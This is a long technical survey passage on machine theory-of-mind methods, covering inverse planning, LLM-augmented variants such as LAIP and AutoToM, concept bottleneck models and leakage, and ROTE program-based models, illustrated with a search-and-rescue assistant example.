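An inverse-planning model is readable because each of its variables has a name. If the assistant gives a 74% probability that the rescuer doesn't know the signal, anyone can trace the figure to the prior, the two doors and the likelihoods in the table. The rescuer can dispute a specific part of it, for example by saying that her radio was too loud for her to hear the second beep. Because beliefs and desires are explicit variables, a developer can also change one of them and recompute the behaviour, which *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) counts as the main strength of the approach. According to the same paper, the main weakness is that someone has to specify by hand how the world works, what people value and how they choose. Performance can suffer when real behaviour doesn't fit those assumptions.

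The assumption about rationality can fail in two ways. First, the observer may use the wrong β. If smoke has disoriented the rescuer and her true β is 0.25, an observer that assumes β = 1 will be 98% sure of her destination after two steps, when it should be 73% sure. Second, her mistakes may follow a pattern, whereas the exponential rule treats departures from the best action as random, with worse actions less likely. A rescuer trained to search clockwise may walk past a nearer room every time, and the observer will mistake her habit for a preference. The planner failed with the panicking driver in a similar way. Estimating β separately for each person helps with random errors but creates an ambiguity, because a detour may mean either that the person has a different goal or that they are less reliable.

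A second weakness is that the observer can only choose from the explanations on its list. Suppose the rescuer is heading for a stairwell just beyond room A, and nobody listed the stairwell as a goal. After two steps the observer will still assign a 98% probability to A, because the probabilities of the listed goals have to add up to 1. Adding an "other" goal, under which she is equally likely to step either way, partly fixes this. If all three goals start equally likely, then after two steps "other" has a probability of about 24% and A falls to 75%. This gives the observer some reason to hold back, though it still doesn't know where she is going. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), a comparison of methods for recognising what people intend, identifies hand-specified goals as a limit shared by Bayesian approaches, especially when people give instructions in ordinary language.

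Longer lists take more computation, because the observer has to solve a planning problem for each combination of beliefs and desires. The second food-truck experiment had only 24 possible worlds, from six arrangements of the carts and two carts that could each be open or closed. A building with 20 rooms, each holding a critical victim, a non-critical victim or nobody, has about 3.5 billion. Baker and colleagues note that exact planning under incomplete information is intractable in general, although approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states.

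### Asking a language model for the hypotheses

Language models can propose explanations of a person's behaviour that no developer listed, and estimate how the person would act if each were true. In LAIP, the method presented in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), a language model generates hypotheses about a person's preferences. At each step, the model considers what the person can see and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis, using a separate call for each one. Ordinary code then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis based on the action the person took.

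One test of LAIP used a variant of the food-truck problem. A person walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and goes back to a Chinese one, passing up a Mexican one that is open. Out of 20 hypotheses, LAIP gave 48.4% of the probability to the correct one, that the person prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o, the language model LAIP used, gave it 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still walked away, the probability LAIP gave to this hypothesis fell to 0.3%.

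In a further test with seven language models, the results of all seven correlated significantly with those of an ideal Bayesian observer when code did the final calculation, with the correlation reaching 0.94 for GPT-4o. When the language model did the calculation itself from the same kind of estimates, the results of only three did. Small models gained most from having code do the arithmetic.

LAIP also did well when circumstances limited someone's choices. In one scenario, a woman who likes Thai and Indian food eats something else at three out of four meals because she is ill or has no other option. When asked directly, the language model put most of its probability on a taste for plain or comfort food. LAIP assigned 37.1% to two of her true preferences, while the direct answer assigned them 4.7%.

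LAIP is less accurate when the person it is modelling has a false belief. The benchmark MMToM-QA includes questions about what a person searching an apartment is looking for. LAIP answered 67.5% of them correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. When the person searching had a false belief, LAIP's score fell to 46.6%, slightly above GPT-4's 42.7% and far below the 68.0% of BIP-ALM, an earlier inverse-planning system. These cases matter most for an assistant that has to recognise when a rescuer is misinformed.

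### Choosing the variables automatically

LAIP still relies on a fixed scheme for what to infer. AutoToM, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe in *AutoToM*, also uses a language model to decide which mental states a problem requires. It works in a loop:

- The language model extracts the states, actions and utterances from a description of events, then proposes the smallest agent model that could answer the question.
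- It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, discards the unlikely ones and estimates the probabilities that link the variables.
- Code combines these estimates into a posterior and scores the model. The score is −*H* − α*n*, where *H* is the entropy (uncertainty) of the answer, *n* is the number of mental variables and α sets the price of each one.
- If the score is too low, AutoToM adds a variable, such as a belief or a goal, or takes an earlier moment into account, and tries again.

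In one test story, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague secretly swaps it for almond milk. AutoToM's first model assigned a 50% probability to the barista believing the pitcher held oat milk and 50% to believing it held almond milk. After AutoToM adjusted the model, the probability that the barista believed it was oat milk rose to 90%.

With GPT-4o as its language model, AutoToM averaged 82.4% on five theory-of-mind benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 74.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the best reasoning model tested. Much of the lead over Gemini comes from MMToM-QA, where AutoToM scored 83.0% and Gemini 54.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the average difference is about 3 percentage points. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores do not show how much a current model would gain from the method. The comparison with older inverse-planning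 systems is more informative because it shows how inflexible hand-built models can be. One of them, LIMP, scored 76.6% on the benchmark it was designed for and 6.5% on another.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the food-truck study using written descriptions of the animations. AutoToM's probabilities correlated with human ratings at 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs, not far below Baker and colleagues' hand-built model. For GPT-4o alone, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.04. The explicit method had an advantage when the agent's knowledge was incomplete, but in an easier task where the agent could see everything, the reasoning model o3-mini did slightly better than AutoToM (0.97 versus 0.93).

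In the most practical test, a helper in a simulated home had to infer another agent's goal, such as setting the table, and help it finish sooner. A helper using AutoToM made the task 27.7% faster. One that used GPT-4o to infer the goal made it 6.8% faster, hardly better than the 6.3% from guessing goals at random. Zhang and colleagues left reasoning models out of this test because they took more than a minute per step.

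However, the scoring rule favours confident models, whether or not they are right. If AutoToM began with only the rescuer's goals, it might infer with 90% confidence, from her walking past the door, that she didn't want to go in. The score could then be high enough for it to stop before adding a variable for whether she knew the signal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes fails to recognise that a mental variable is relevant. An assistant would be safer if it always included the belief variables that affect what it should say, even when its confidence is high without them.

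### When an opaque model supplies the numbers

Both systems keep the structure of inverse planning, so a reader can see which explanations they evaluated, how likely each one made the person's actions, and how those likelihoods combine into the answer. Because code combines them, the displayed likelihoods determine the answer. Zhang and colleagues note that users can find and correct mistakes in the model by inspecting these steps, and give an example in which human feedback improved it.

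The likelihoods are harder to explain when a language model estimates them. In the corridor example, 0.88 follows from a two-step difference in distance and a β of 1, and anyone who disagrees can dispute either. If a language model estimates that an uninformed rescuer has a 90% chance of walking past the door, there is no such calculation to inspect. Asking the model for a reason only produces a post-hoc explanation, which is open to Rudin's objection. The list of hypotheses is also hard to check. Gelpí and colleagues warn that language models may propose stereotyped explanations of people, and a table of probabilities doesn't show which explanations the model left out.

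Some designs rely on the language model more than others. In CLIPS, which *CEMIR vs. FISER* describes, the language model scores only how likely an instruction would be under each possible plan, within an inverse-planning framework that also uses the person's actions. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) gives the language model a larger role. Its robot works on a construction task with a person whose target it cannot see. A language model predicts what the person would do for each possible target, then judges how well those predictions match what the person did. The resulting table of goals and probabilities looks much like one from a hand-built model, but each likelihood depends on the language model for both the prediction and the comparison.

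It is sensible to calculate whatever has a known structure, such as walking distances and lines of sight, and to use a language model for what people say and for explanations that nobody anticipated. Developers can also replace some of the language model's estimates with measurements. For example, the experimenters in the Minecraft exercise can count how often uninformed players walked past a door after a double beep and use that frequency as the likelihood. If they have no such count, the assistant can mark the figure as a language model's estimate, so that a rescuer who disagrees with its conclusion knows which number to question first.

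## Training a network whose internal features have names

Inverse planning needs someone to specify in advance how people choose. A network like ToMnet learns this from recordings, but stores it as unnamed numbers. Oguntola and colleagues combined the two approaches in their model of the Minecraft rescuers. They wrote rules for what a player believes and how she moves, and trained a network only to map beliefs to intent. They then reorganised the network's internal features so that ten had names, such as "critical victim in field of view".

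### A network between two sets of rules

The belief model is a grid covering the building. Each square holds a probability for every type of block that could be there, including doors and victims. When the player sees a square, the probability of what it actually contains is set to 1. After each step of about half a second, the probabilities move back towards being equal by the rule *b* → (*b* + ε)/(1 + *K*ε), where *K* is the number of block types and ε, set at 0.01, controls the speed of forgetting. With ten types, the probability for a square the player no longer sees would fall from 100% to 45% in five seconds and 23% in ten, which is much faster than most people forget a room. The grid represents beliefs about where things are, but not beliefs about what signals mean, such as what a player thinks two beeps mean.

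The action model is A* search, a standard route-finding algorithm. It takes the grid and a destination and returns the next action, such as turning left, opening a door or treating a victim. The desire model sits between the two. It is a neural network that takes the grid and gives each square a probability of being the player's destination.

Training this network was difficult because nobody had recorded what the players intended. The usual solution would be to compare the predicted action with the real one and pass the error back to the network. That does not work through A*, because a small change in the network's output usually leaves the chosen action the same and occasionally switches it abruptly, so the error gives no direction for improvement. Oguntola and colleagues trained a second network first, in two stages:

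1. They took belief grids from the recordings and sampled an imaginary destination for each, choosing among squares believed to hold a victim or a door and favouring nearer ones in proportion to 1/distance. A* then supplied the action that a player heading there would take. From these examples the second network, the inverse action model, learned to work backwards from a grid and an action to a destination.
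2. They ran this network on the players' real actions. Its guesses, combined where possible with the place the player actually reached next, became the labels for training the desire model.

The first stage is a form of inverse planning in which a network learns the calculation once, instead of a planner running for every observation. The labels therefore reflect a planner's assumptions that players take the shortest route and prefer what is close. The places players actually reached correct some of the errors these assumptions cause.

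### Giving each concept its own axis

At any layer, a network's state is a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. A concept such as "critical victim in view" is usually spread over many of these dimensions, and each dimension responds to many concepts. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, introduced a layer that reorganises this space:

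ẑ = *Q*ᵀ*W*(*z* − μ)

*z* is the list of activations at one moment and μ is their average over the data, so subtracting μ centres the activations on zero. *W* is the whitening matrix, which satisfies *W*ᵀ*W* = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying by *W* removes the correlations between dimensions and gives every dimension the same spread. *Q* is a rotation, and its column *q*ⱼ is the axis reserved for concept *j*.

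For example, suppose a layer has two activations, each with a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, so they usually rise and fall together. The whitening matrix then has 2/3 on its diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere. If both activations average 3 above their means when a critical victim is in view, whitening moves that average from (3, 3) to (1, 1). A rotation of 45 degrees then takes it to (1.41, 0), so the concept lies along the first axis alone.

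To find the rotation *Q*, the researchers collect examples of each concept and compute their average value on that concept's axis. They choose *Q* to make the sum of these averages as large as possible. Training alternates between teaching the network its main task with *Q* fixed and adjusting *Q* with the rest of the network fixed. For the rescuers, the examples of each concept were the belief grids from moments when that concept applied.

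Chen and colleagues tested the method on networks that recognise scenes in photographs. After one extra pass through the training data, the networks' accuracy was within one percentage point of the originals'. The average similarity between the activations for different concepts, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.05 with whitening and about 0.74 without it. The similarity was also about 0.74 in a network trained to classify the concepts in that layer, so a layer can distinguish concepts well without keeping them on separate axes.

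An axis's name can still be misleading. In an early layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. Researchers name an axis after the concept in the examples they used to align it, but the axis may respond to something simpler that those examples share. Whitening also forces all the axes to be uncorrelated, although many concepts occur together, as Chen and colleagues note of airplanes and sky. In the rescue task, critical victims die after five minutes, so seeing one alive is correlated with the mission timer. Each player also received exactly one of three briefings, so the briefing labels are correlated with each other and the axes cannot match them exactly.

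### What the rescue experiment found

Oguntola and colleagues held out 15 of their 75 recordings of human players for testing. The model had to predict which victim a player would treat or which room she would enter next. It made a prediction every half second, and its most frequent prediction since her last visit to a victim or room counted as its answer. The ten concepts covered three things that could be in view (a door or opening, a critical victim, a non-critical victim), four ranges of the mission timer and the three briefings. The table gives the accuracy with different sets of concepts for networks trained from scratch and for networks that started from the weights of the trained, unwhitened network.

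| Named concepts | From scratch | From a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None (no whitening) | 73.0% | – |
| View (3) | 41.2% | 54.9% |
| View and timer (7) | 69.2% | 77.9% |
| View, timer and briefing (10) | 84.0% | 84.1% |

The gain from 73.0% to 84.0% is large, but it comes from 15 recordings and has no error bars. It is also unclear whether naming the features caused it. The briefing labels came from the experimenters' records of what each player had been told, and the unwhitened network never received that information. A fairer comparison would train an ordinary network to predict the same labels as an extra task. Without the briefing concepts, whitening improved on 73.0% only when training started from the existing network.

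The 41.2% figure is harder to explain. Naming three axes leaves all the others unconstrained, and Chen and colleagues lost less than one point when they named three concepts at a time. The 32-point fall therefore seems more likely to come from a failure of training than from making the network readable, and starting from a trained network recovered part of the loss.

The network also lacks direct information about the concept that matters most to the assistant, which is whether a rescuer knows the signal. Its input is the belief grid, which contains neither the timer nor the briefing, so it can only infer her knowledge from traces in the grid, such as which parts of the building she has seen recently. Oguntola and colleagues do not report how often that inference was right.

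They used a concept's activation to estimate its importance to the forecast. Some of the patterns make sense. For example, when the model predicted that a player was heading for a critical victim, the axes for the timer after five minutes showed no activation. They also trained a decision tree to classify the predicted destination as a critical victim, a non-critical victim or an opening, using only the concept activations. The tree was right in 93.0% of cases, and another simple classifier was right in 92.0%.

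The activations therefore carry a lot of information about the type of destination, though three of the ten concepts record which of these types is in view. The test does not require the tree to identify which room or victim the model selected. It also does not show that the model used the concepts, because some of the network's connections bypass the whitened layer. Chen and colleagues measured importance more directly by shuffling the values on one axis among examples and checking how much the error grew. This is one of several tests of whether a readable account is faithful. Without one, a reader could not tell whether a forecast depended on a high value for "does not know the signal" or on something else.

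The experiment stopped at prediction, so no assistant gave advice based on these concepts, and no player or coordinator ever used such an explanation.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI with a chart in which the most accurate methods were the hardest to explain. Rudin, who considers this trade-off a myth, objected that the chart did not plot real data. Oguntola and colleagues present their result as evidence that interpretability can raise accuracy under the right conditions. In their comparison, one readable network beat one opaque network that had less information. The photograph experiments are better evidence that features can be named with little loss of accuracy, because the networks were otherwise nearly the same. However, whitening constrains a network only slightly, since the network can still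 use all its unnamed axes.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a network with two parts. One function, *g*, turns the input into named concepts, and a second, *f*, makes the prediction from those concepts alone, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). In one medical example, *g* detects bone spurs and other signs in an X-ray, and *f* uses them to grade arthritis. Developers can train the two parts independently, with *f* learning from the true concept labels. They can also train them in sequence, with *f* learning from *g*'s outputs, or jointly, with a setting that balances accuracy on the concepts against accuracy on the task. All three versions had errors comparable to those of standard networks.

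The bottleneck also lets people correct the model. A coordinator who knows that a rescuer heard the briefing could change "knows the signal" from 0.2 to 1, and *f* would compute a new forecast. This is useful only if the concepts cover what matters. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) states this condition as *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0, meaning that once the concepts *C* are known, the input *X* adds almost no information about the answer *Y*. A strict bottleneck with only 22 concepts identified bird species with 47.6% accuracy, while a network with the same concepts and 500 unnamed features reached 73.3%.

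So the trade-off exists when the list of concepts is incomplete, but may disappear when the list is nearly complete. For models of people, the list will usually be incomplete. A rescuer's next move may depend on fatigue, a noise or a half-remembered floor plan, and nobody can label all of these in advance.

### When a feature carries more than its name

Even a strict bottleneck may let other information through, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Suppose *g* must output a high number whenever a critical victim is in view. It could output 0.91 when other signs suggest that the rescuer will turn left and 0.97 when they suggest right, and *f* could learn to use the difference. The display would show "critical victim in view" both times, and the concept would score perfectly on accuracy.

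Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms of leakage. In task leakage, a feature contains more information about the answer than the true concept does. In inter-concept leakage, it contains more information about another concept than the true labels would explain. Either form can stop a correction from working. If the victim feature also contains hidden traces of "does not know the signal", changing the "does not know the signal" feature by hand leaves those traces in place, and the forecast may hardly change.

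*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an extreme case in which a network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even from concepts that were barely informative about the answer. The network still achieved high accuracy by using the concepts' exact probabilities. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, traced learned concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it.

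Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a way to measure it. One simple classifier predicts the answer from the true concept labels, and another predicts it from the model's concept outputs. If the second does better, the outputs must contain information about the answer that the labels do not.

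Several remedies exist, each with a cost:

- The developer can round every concept to 0 or 1. By the definition in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), leakage is the information in the probabilities that is missing from the rounded values, so rounding removes all of it. It also removes honest uncertainty. An assistant that is 55% sure a rescuer doesn't know the signal should not behave as though it were certain.
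- The developer can train the two parts independently. Because *f* then sees only true labels, it never learns to read anything into the decimals, but this version loses the most accuracy when concepts are missing.
- The developer can penalise surplus information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that standard training only requires the concept to be predictable from the feature. Its alternative also requires the feature to be predictable from the concept, which leaves little room for anything else.
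- The developer can give the surplus its own channel, beside the concepts, and control how much the model relies on it.

The last option is attractive for agent models because it allows for an incomplete list of concepts. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) used it in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead of whitening, which they criticised for assuming that concepts do not overlap. Their agents combine named beliefs with an unnamed remainder, and training pushes the mutual information between the two towards zero to keep the remainder from duplicating the beliefs.

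They tested this in a simulated game in which a team tries to hide a target from an adversary. The named beliefs included which landmark was the target. With them, the team's average reward was 2.21, compared with 1.89 without them, and the adversary's reward barely changed. These are preliminary results from one simple environment. The network learned the beliefs from the true state of the game, so they are the agent's best estimate of the facts. To model a rescuer who is mistaken, a developer needs labels for what she believes, which are much harder to obtain.

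A model can still rely on the remainder when it is kept in a separate channel. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this reliance by replacing the channel's content with something unrelated to the input and counting how often the prediction stays the same. They found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the channel, and that penalising disagreement between the two predictions reduced this reliance.

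They also show that a model may bypass its concepts even when the list is complete. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. A weighted sum cannot express that rule, so a model whose final step is a weighted sum has to get the answer through the side channel. Making the final step easier to read can therefore make the result depend less on the concepts.

### Is some leakage acceptable?

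Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. If the concepts are incomplete, the explanation is partial either way, but a leaky model can predict well while a model without leakage predicts poorly. He argues that models should instead keep information about each concept in a known place, so that people can still correct it. To encourage this, he adds a training term that penalises wrong answers when every concept has been set to its true value.

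With this term, the network with 500 unnamed features recognised the concepts about as well as the strict bottleneck did, and simulated human corrections raised its accuracy. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted features for each bird species, compared with about 4.5 for two strict bottlenecks trained from different starting points. Without the extra term, the network shared only 2.0 with the strict bottleneck.

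This is a strong reply to the claim that leakage always makes a model uninterpretable, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to act on the model's reason as well as its prediction. Most of the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must come from unnamed features, so in many cases the named concepts alone would not have been enough to identify the bird. That may not matter for a bird guide, but a rescue assistant that acts on the wrong reason will give the wrong advice. A sensible compromise is to run the model with and without its unnamed features, and to show the named concepts as the reason only when the two predictions agree.

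### Choosing concepts for agents that act

Most of this work concerns classifying images. Concept-based agents instead choose a series of actions, and their concepts can help explain failures. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives the example of two agents that collide. If each acts only on the concept values it predicts, a developer can check which of them estimated the other's position incorrectly.

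*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) presents a method for automatically choosing which concepts to include from a list of candidates. The method counts a concept as relevant if leaving it out would merge situations that call for different actions. "Knows the signal" therefore belongs in the rescue model, because two rescuers who hear the same beeps at the same door will act differently if only one of them knows the signal.

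Their method looks for the set of concepts that minimises ε, the largest difference in an action's value between two situations that the concepts do not distinguish. They prove that the agent then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² compared with the best possible policy, where γ is how much a reward one step later counts relative to one now. If γ is 0.99, this limit is 20,000 times ε, so it is more useful for choosing concepts than as a practical guarantee. In tests with perfect concept detectors, the method beat simpler ways of choosing concepts in four of five environments.

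The results also show that agents need both enough concepts and accurate detectors for them. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, scored from 0 to 100, agents with only two concepts never exceeded 38, and agents whose concept detectors were 85% accurate never exceeded 43. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, the score was 77.

The choice of concepts can matter less when the system only has to recognise what kind of partner it has. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* compared sets of 44, 11 and 6 intentions in Overcooked, as well as a set of 6 basic moves. Average scores were similar, with a small advantage for the more detailed intentions. The system used the concepts to pick one of a few prepared strategies, and a rough description of the partner may be enough for that. All the partners were simulated.

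Another approach lets the network find its own concepts. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains cooperating agents to compress what they observe into a small number of concept slots, and requires each agent to be able to reconstruct its observation from them. The agents performed competitively in games such as StarCraft. But the slots have no names, so someone has to work out what each one means, as with ToMnet's embeddings.

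*Prism* (2026) shows that a concept can matter to an agent's play even when no one can say what the concept means. Its Go-playing agent assigns each position to a numbered concept and won every game against the program GnuGo. When the researchers replaced its moves under concept C16 with random legal ones, it won only 51.8% of its games. C16 covered 15.4% of positions, and that many random moves would weaken any player, so the fall partly reflects how often the concept occurs. Still, the result is evidence that C16 has a causal role. The rescue experiment names its features but lacks this kind of evidence, and an agent model needs both the names and the evidence.

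### Whether people can use the concepts

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation on agents of this kind, says the most pressing need is for studies with people. The best evidence so far comes from classification. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 705 people either to spot fraudulent emails or to tell two species of sparrow apart. Some worked alone, and others saw a model's answer, its answer with six concepts, or its answer with six concepts they could change. The model was right on eight items out of ten.

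| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts as well as the model's answer helped little more than showing the answer alone, and the differences between the three kinds of support were not statistically significant. With emails, though, the concepts helped people resist the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. About a third of the people who could adjust the concepts never did. With sparrows, those who adjusted at least one were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than the answer-only group. They may have been more motivated to begin with, though with emails, people who adjusted concepts did not do significantly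 better than the answer-only group.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that people made fewer changes over time, apparently because they had learned how the model behaved. According to the paper, this kind of explanation also depends on users probing the model step by step, which a rescuer has no time to do during a search.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task feels difficult and the concepts are easy to verify, like the stripes on a bird's chest. In the rescue model, a coordinator could check the timer at a glance and confirm from a camera what is in view. But she could not see whether a rescuer understands the beeps, which is the concept the assistant would act on. The rescuer is best placed to check that, since she knows what she was told.

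## Writing the model of a person as code or plain sentences

A network with named concepts can describe a person only with the concepts its developer labelled before training. A language model can instead write a new description of each person it observes, either as a short program that acts as she does or as sentences about what she knows and wants. A developer can run the program and compare its actions with hers, but a person or another model has to interpret the sentences to get a prediction from them.

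### How ROTE writes and weighs programs

Much everyday behaviour follows a routine. A driver can expect a pedestrian to wait for the green light and then cross, without working out where she is going. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, represent such routines as small computer programs. Their method is called ROTE, short for Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables. It describes a person by a few internal states, such as "searching" or "carrying a block", with rules for what to do in each state and when to switch. It makes a prediction in four steps:

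1. A language model receives a record of what the person has seen and done, and writes 30 short Python programs that could have produced it.
2. ROTE runs each program on the recorded situations and compares its choices with the person's. If a program matches none of them, the language model writes a replacement.
3. Bayes' rule gives each program a weight according to how well it matched.
4. ROTE runs the programs on the current situation and predicts the action with the most weight behind it.

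The weight comes from this formula:

P(program | actions) ∝ P(program) × P(action 1 | program) × P(action 2 | program) × …

The prior, P(program), is the probability that the language model gave to the program's text, and it tends to be lower for longer programs. Each program chooses one action per step, but people don't follow routines perfectly, so ROTE gives the chosen action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With six possible actions and an illustrative ε of 0.1, the chosen action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the other five has a probability of 0.1/5, or 0.02.

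Suppose a rescuer takes five steps along a corridor, passing a door after a double beep. Program A follows the right-hand wall and ignores beeps. Program B follows the same wall but enters a room after a double beep. A predicts all five steps correctly, so their probability under A is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. B gets the step at the door wrong, so their probability under B is 0.9⁴ × 0.02, or 0.013, which is 45 times lower. If the two programs started out equally likely, A now has 98% of the weight. If B had started out ten times as likely, A would still have 82%. When she does something that neither program predicted, both probabilities fall by the same factor and the programs' relative weights stay the same.

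The value of ε matters in the same way as β does in inverse planning. If ε were 0.3, a miss would reduce the program's likelihood by a factor of only about 12, and the observer would need more evidence to abandon a program.

### What ROTE can predict

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two simulated settings. In Construction, a gridworld, agents patrol or carry coloured blocks according to one of ten handwritten scripts, which ROTE never sees. In Partnr, a household simulator, a language model controls a robot that does chores such as clearing toys from a bedroom. ROTE must predict which of 19 tools, such as one for picking something up, the robot will use next.

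The table compares ROTE with AutoToM, the automated form of inverse planning, and with asking a language model for the next action. It gives each method's share of correct predictions with the best of three language models and, for ROTE, the best of several prompting variants. The predictions run about ten steps ahead in the gridworld and one step ahead in the household setting.

| Method | Gridworld, scripted agents | Gridworld, human players | Household simulator |
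|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| Asking a language model | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% | 5% |
| Guessing at random | 17% | 17% | 5% |

ROTE also did significantly better than behaviour cloning in all three cases. In the gridworld, the behaviour-cloning network had been trained on 900 recordings of the scripted agents, while ROTE was given only the recording it had to continue.

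AutoToM's scores are weak evidence about inverse planning in general. All three language models were small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters, and AutoToM scored zero with two of them. Its developers tested it with the much stronger GPT-4o. The table does show that a small language model can write a useful program even when it can't predict the same person's actions directly.

The human players were ten people who acted out the ten scripts from descriptions, taking 30 steps for each. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a player's game and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the players' next actions about as accurately as these 25 people did, even though the predictors had first watched three other recordings to learn how the game worked. However, the players were following routines the researchers had given them, which suits a method that looks for routines, and predicting people who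 choose their own goals would be harder.

ROTE predicted repetitive behaviour, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down, better than people did. People were much better at predicting a clockwise patrol or someone moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Jha and colleagues suggest that stronger language models may be needed to close this gap. They also found that forcing the programs into a strict set of states reduced accuracy in the household simulator but not with scripted agents. They conclude that inverse planning may be better suited to agents with goals and incomplete information.

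A program can also be reused in new surroundings. In one test, ROTE watched a scripted agent for 20 steps, then used the same programs and weights to predict its next 10 actions in a different grid. Its accuracy fell but was still higher than every other method's. Reuse also saves time, because the language model has to write the programs only once. This makes ROTE's first prediction slower than cloning or direct prompting, but later predictions only require running the programs. That would help an assistant that must forecast the routes of several rescuers many steps ahead.

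### When the wrong program fits

ROTE predicts actions and does not infer beliefs. Jha and colleagues reply that if a belief is a disposition to act in certain ways, inferring a person's internal states and rules amounts to inferring her beliefs. But in the rescue case, Program A fits both a rescuer who doesn't know the signal and, for a while, one who has somewhere more urgent to go. Unlike an inverse-planning model, the program doesn't represent the rescuer's beliefs, so it can't update them when the assistant explains the signal and will predict that she keeps ignoring the beeps.

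Different programs can also produce identical behaviour. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for the rules people follow when they get a puzzle wrong. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A language model edits a few lines of a program that solves the puzzle, and the method keeps the edited program only if it outputs exactly the person's wrong answer.

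This method explained 49.1% of 7,402 wrong attempts, about twice the share explained by trying every possible change to a single line. The programs were often simpler than the correct solution, which suggests that people had settled for an easier rule. But the method found a median of two different programs for each error it could explain, and four or more for at least a quarter of those errors. Two programs that produce the same answer once may produce different answers the next time, so an observer should keep several, as ROTE does, and not treat the one with the most weight as a fact about the person.

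*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) is similarly cautious about programs that imitate rock-paper-scissors players. It treats them as hypotheses and examines the simplest ones that fit well instead of those that fit best. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) warn that automatically written models often favor predictive accuracy over plausible structure. Such models may also contain parameters whose values the data cannot determine. Their system, DisCo, has one component that rejects models with an invalid structure and another that removes redundant parameters.

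*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) adds that a search guided by a language model inherits biases from the model's training data. It suggests using brain recordings to choose between programs that predict the same choices. A rescue assistant could instead ask the person it is modelling.

Even readable code can mislead. Jha and colleagues did not test whether reading a program helps people understand the person it describes, and some of their examples are discouraging. ROTE can ask the language model to summarise an agent's behaviour before it writes any code, and one such summary described an agent on a fixed patrol as exploring at random. In the household simulator, one program appears to cover exploring, picking things up and putting them down, but it first checks whether the exploring tool is available and, if so, explores without ever reaching the other instructions. A programmer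 would notice this by running the code, but a rescuer who can't read Python would need someone to translate it, and the translation could introduce new errors.

### Sentences with confidence scores

A model of a person written in plain sentences needs no translation. ChatGPT's stored memories, which are written notes about a user, are a familiar example. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system that observes what someone does on a computer and keeps a list of statements about them. A wedding invitation on the screen might lead it to add "is invited to a friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0 and "needs to buy or rent a suit" with a confidence of 0.4. The system stores each statement with the observations and reasoning behind it, and a score for how quickly it will go out of date. This is close to the explicit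 record that Mirsky and colleagues proposed.

The General User Model, or GUM, processes each new observation, such as a screenshot or an email, in four stages:

- The audit stage blocks information that the user would probably not want it to keep.
- The proposal stage has a language model interpret the observation, write statements about the user and give each one a confidence score.
- The retrieval stage finds earlier statements on the same subject.
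- The revision stage rewrites old statements in light of the new ones, and can raise or lower their confidence.

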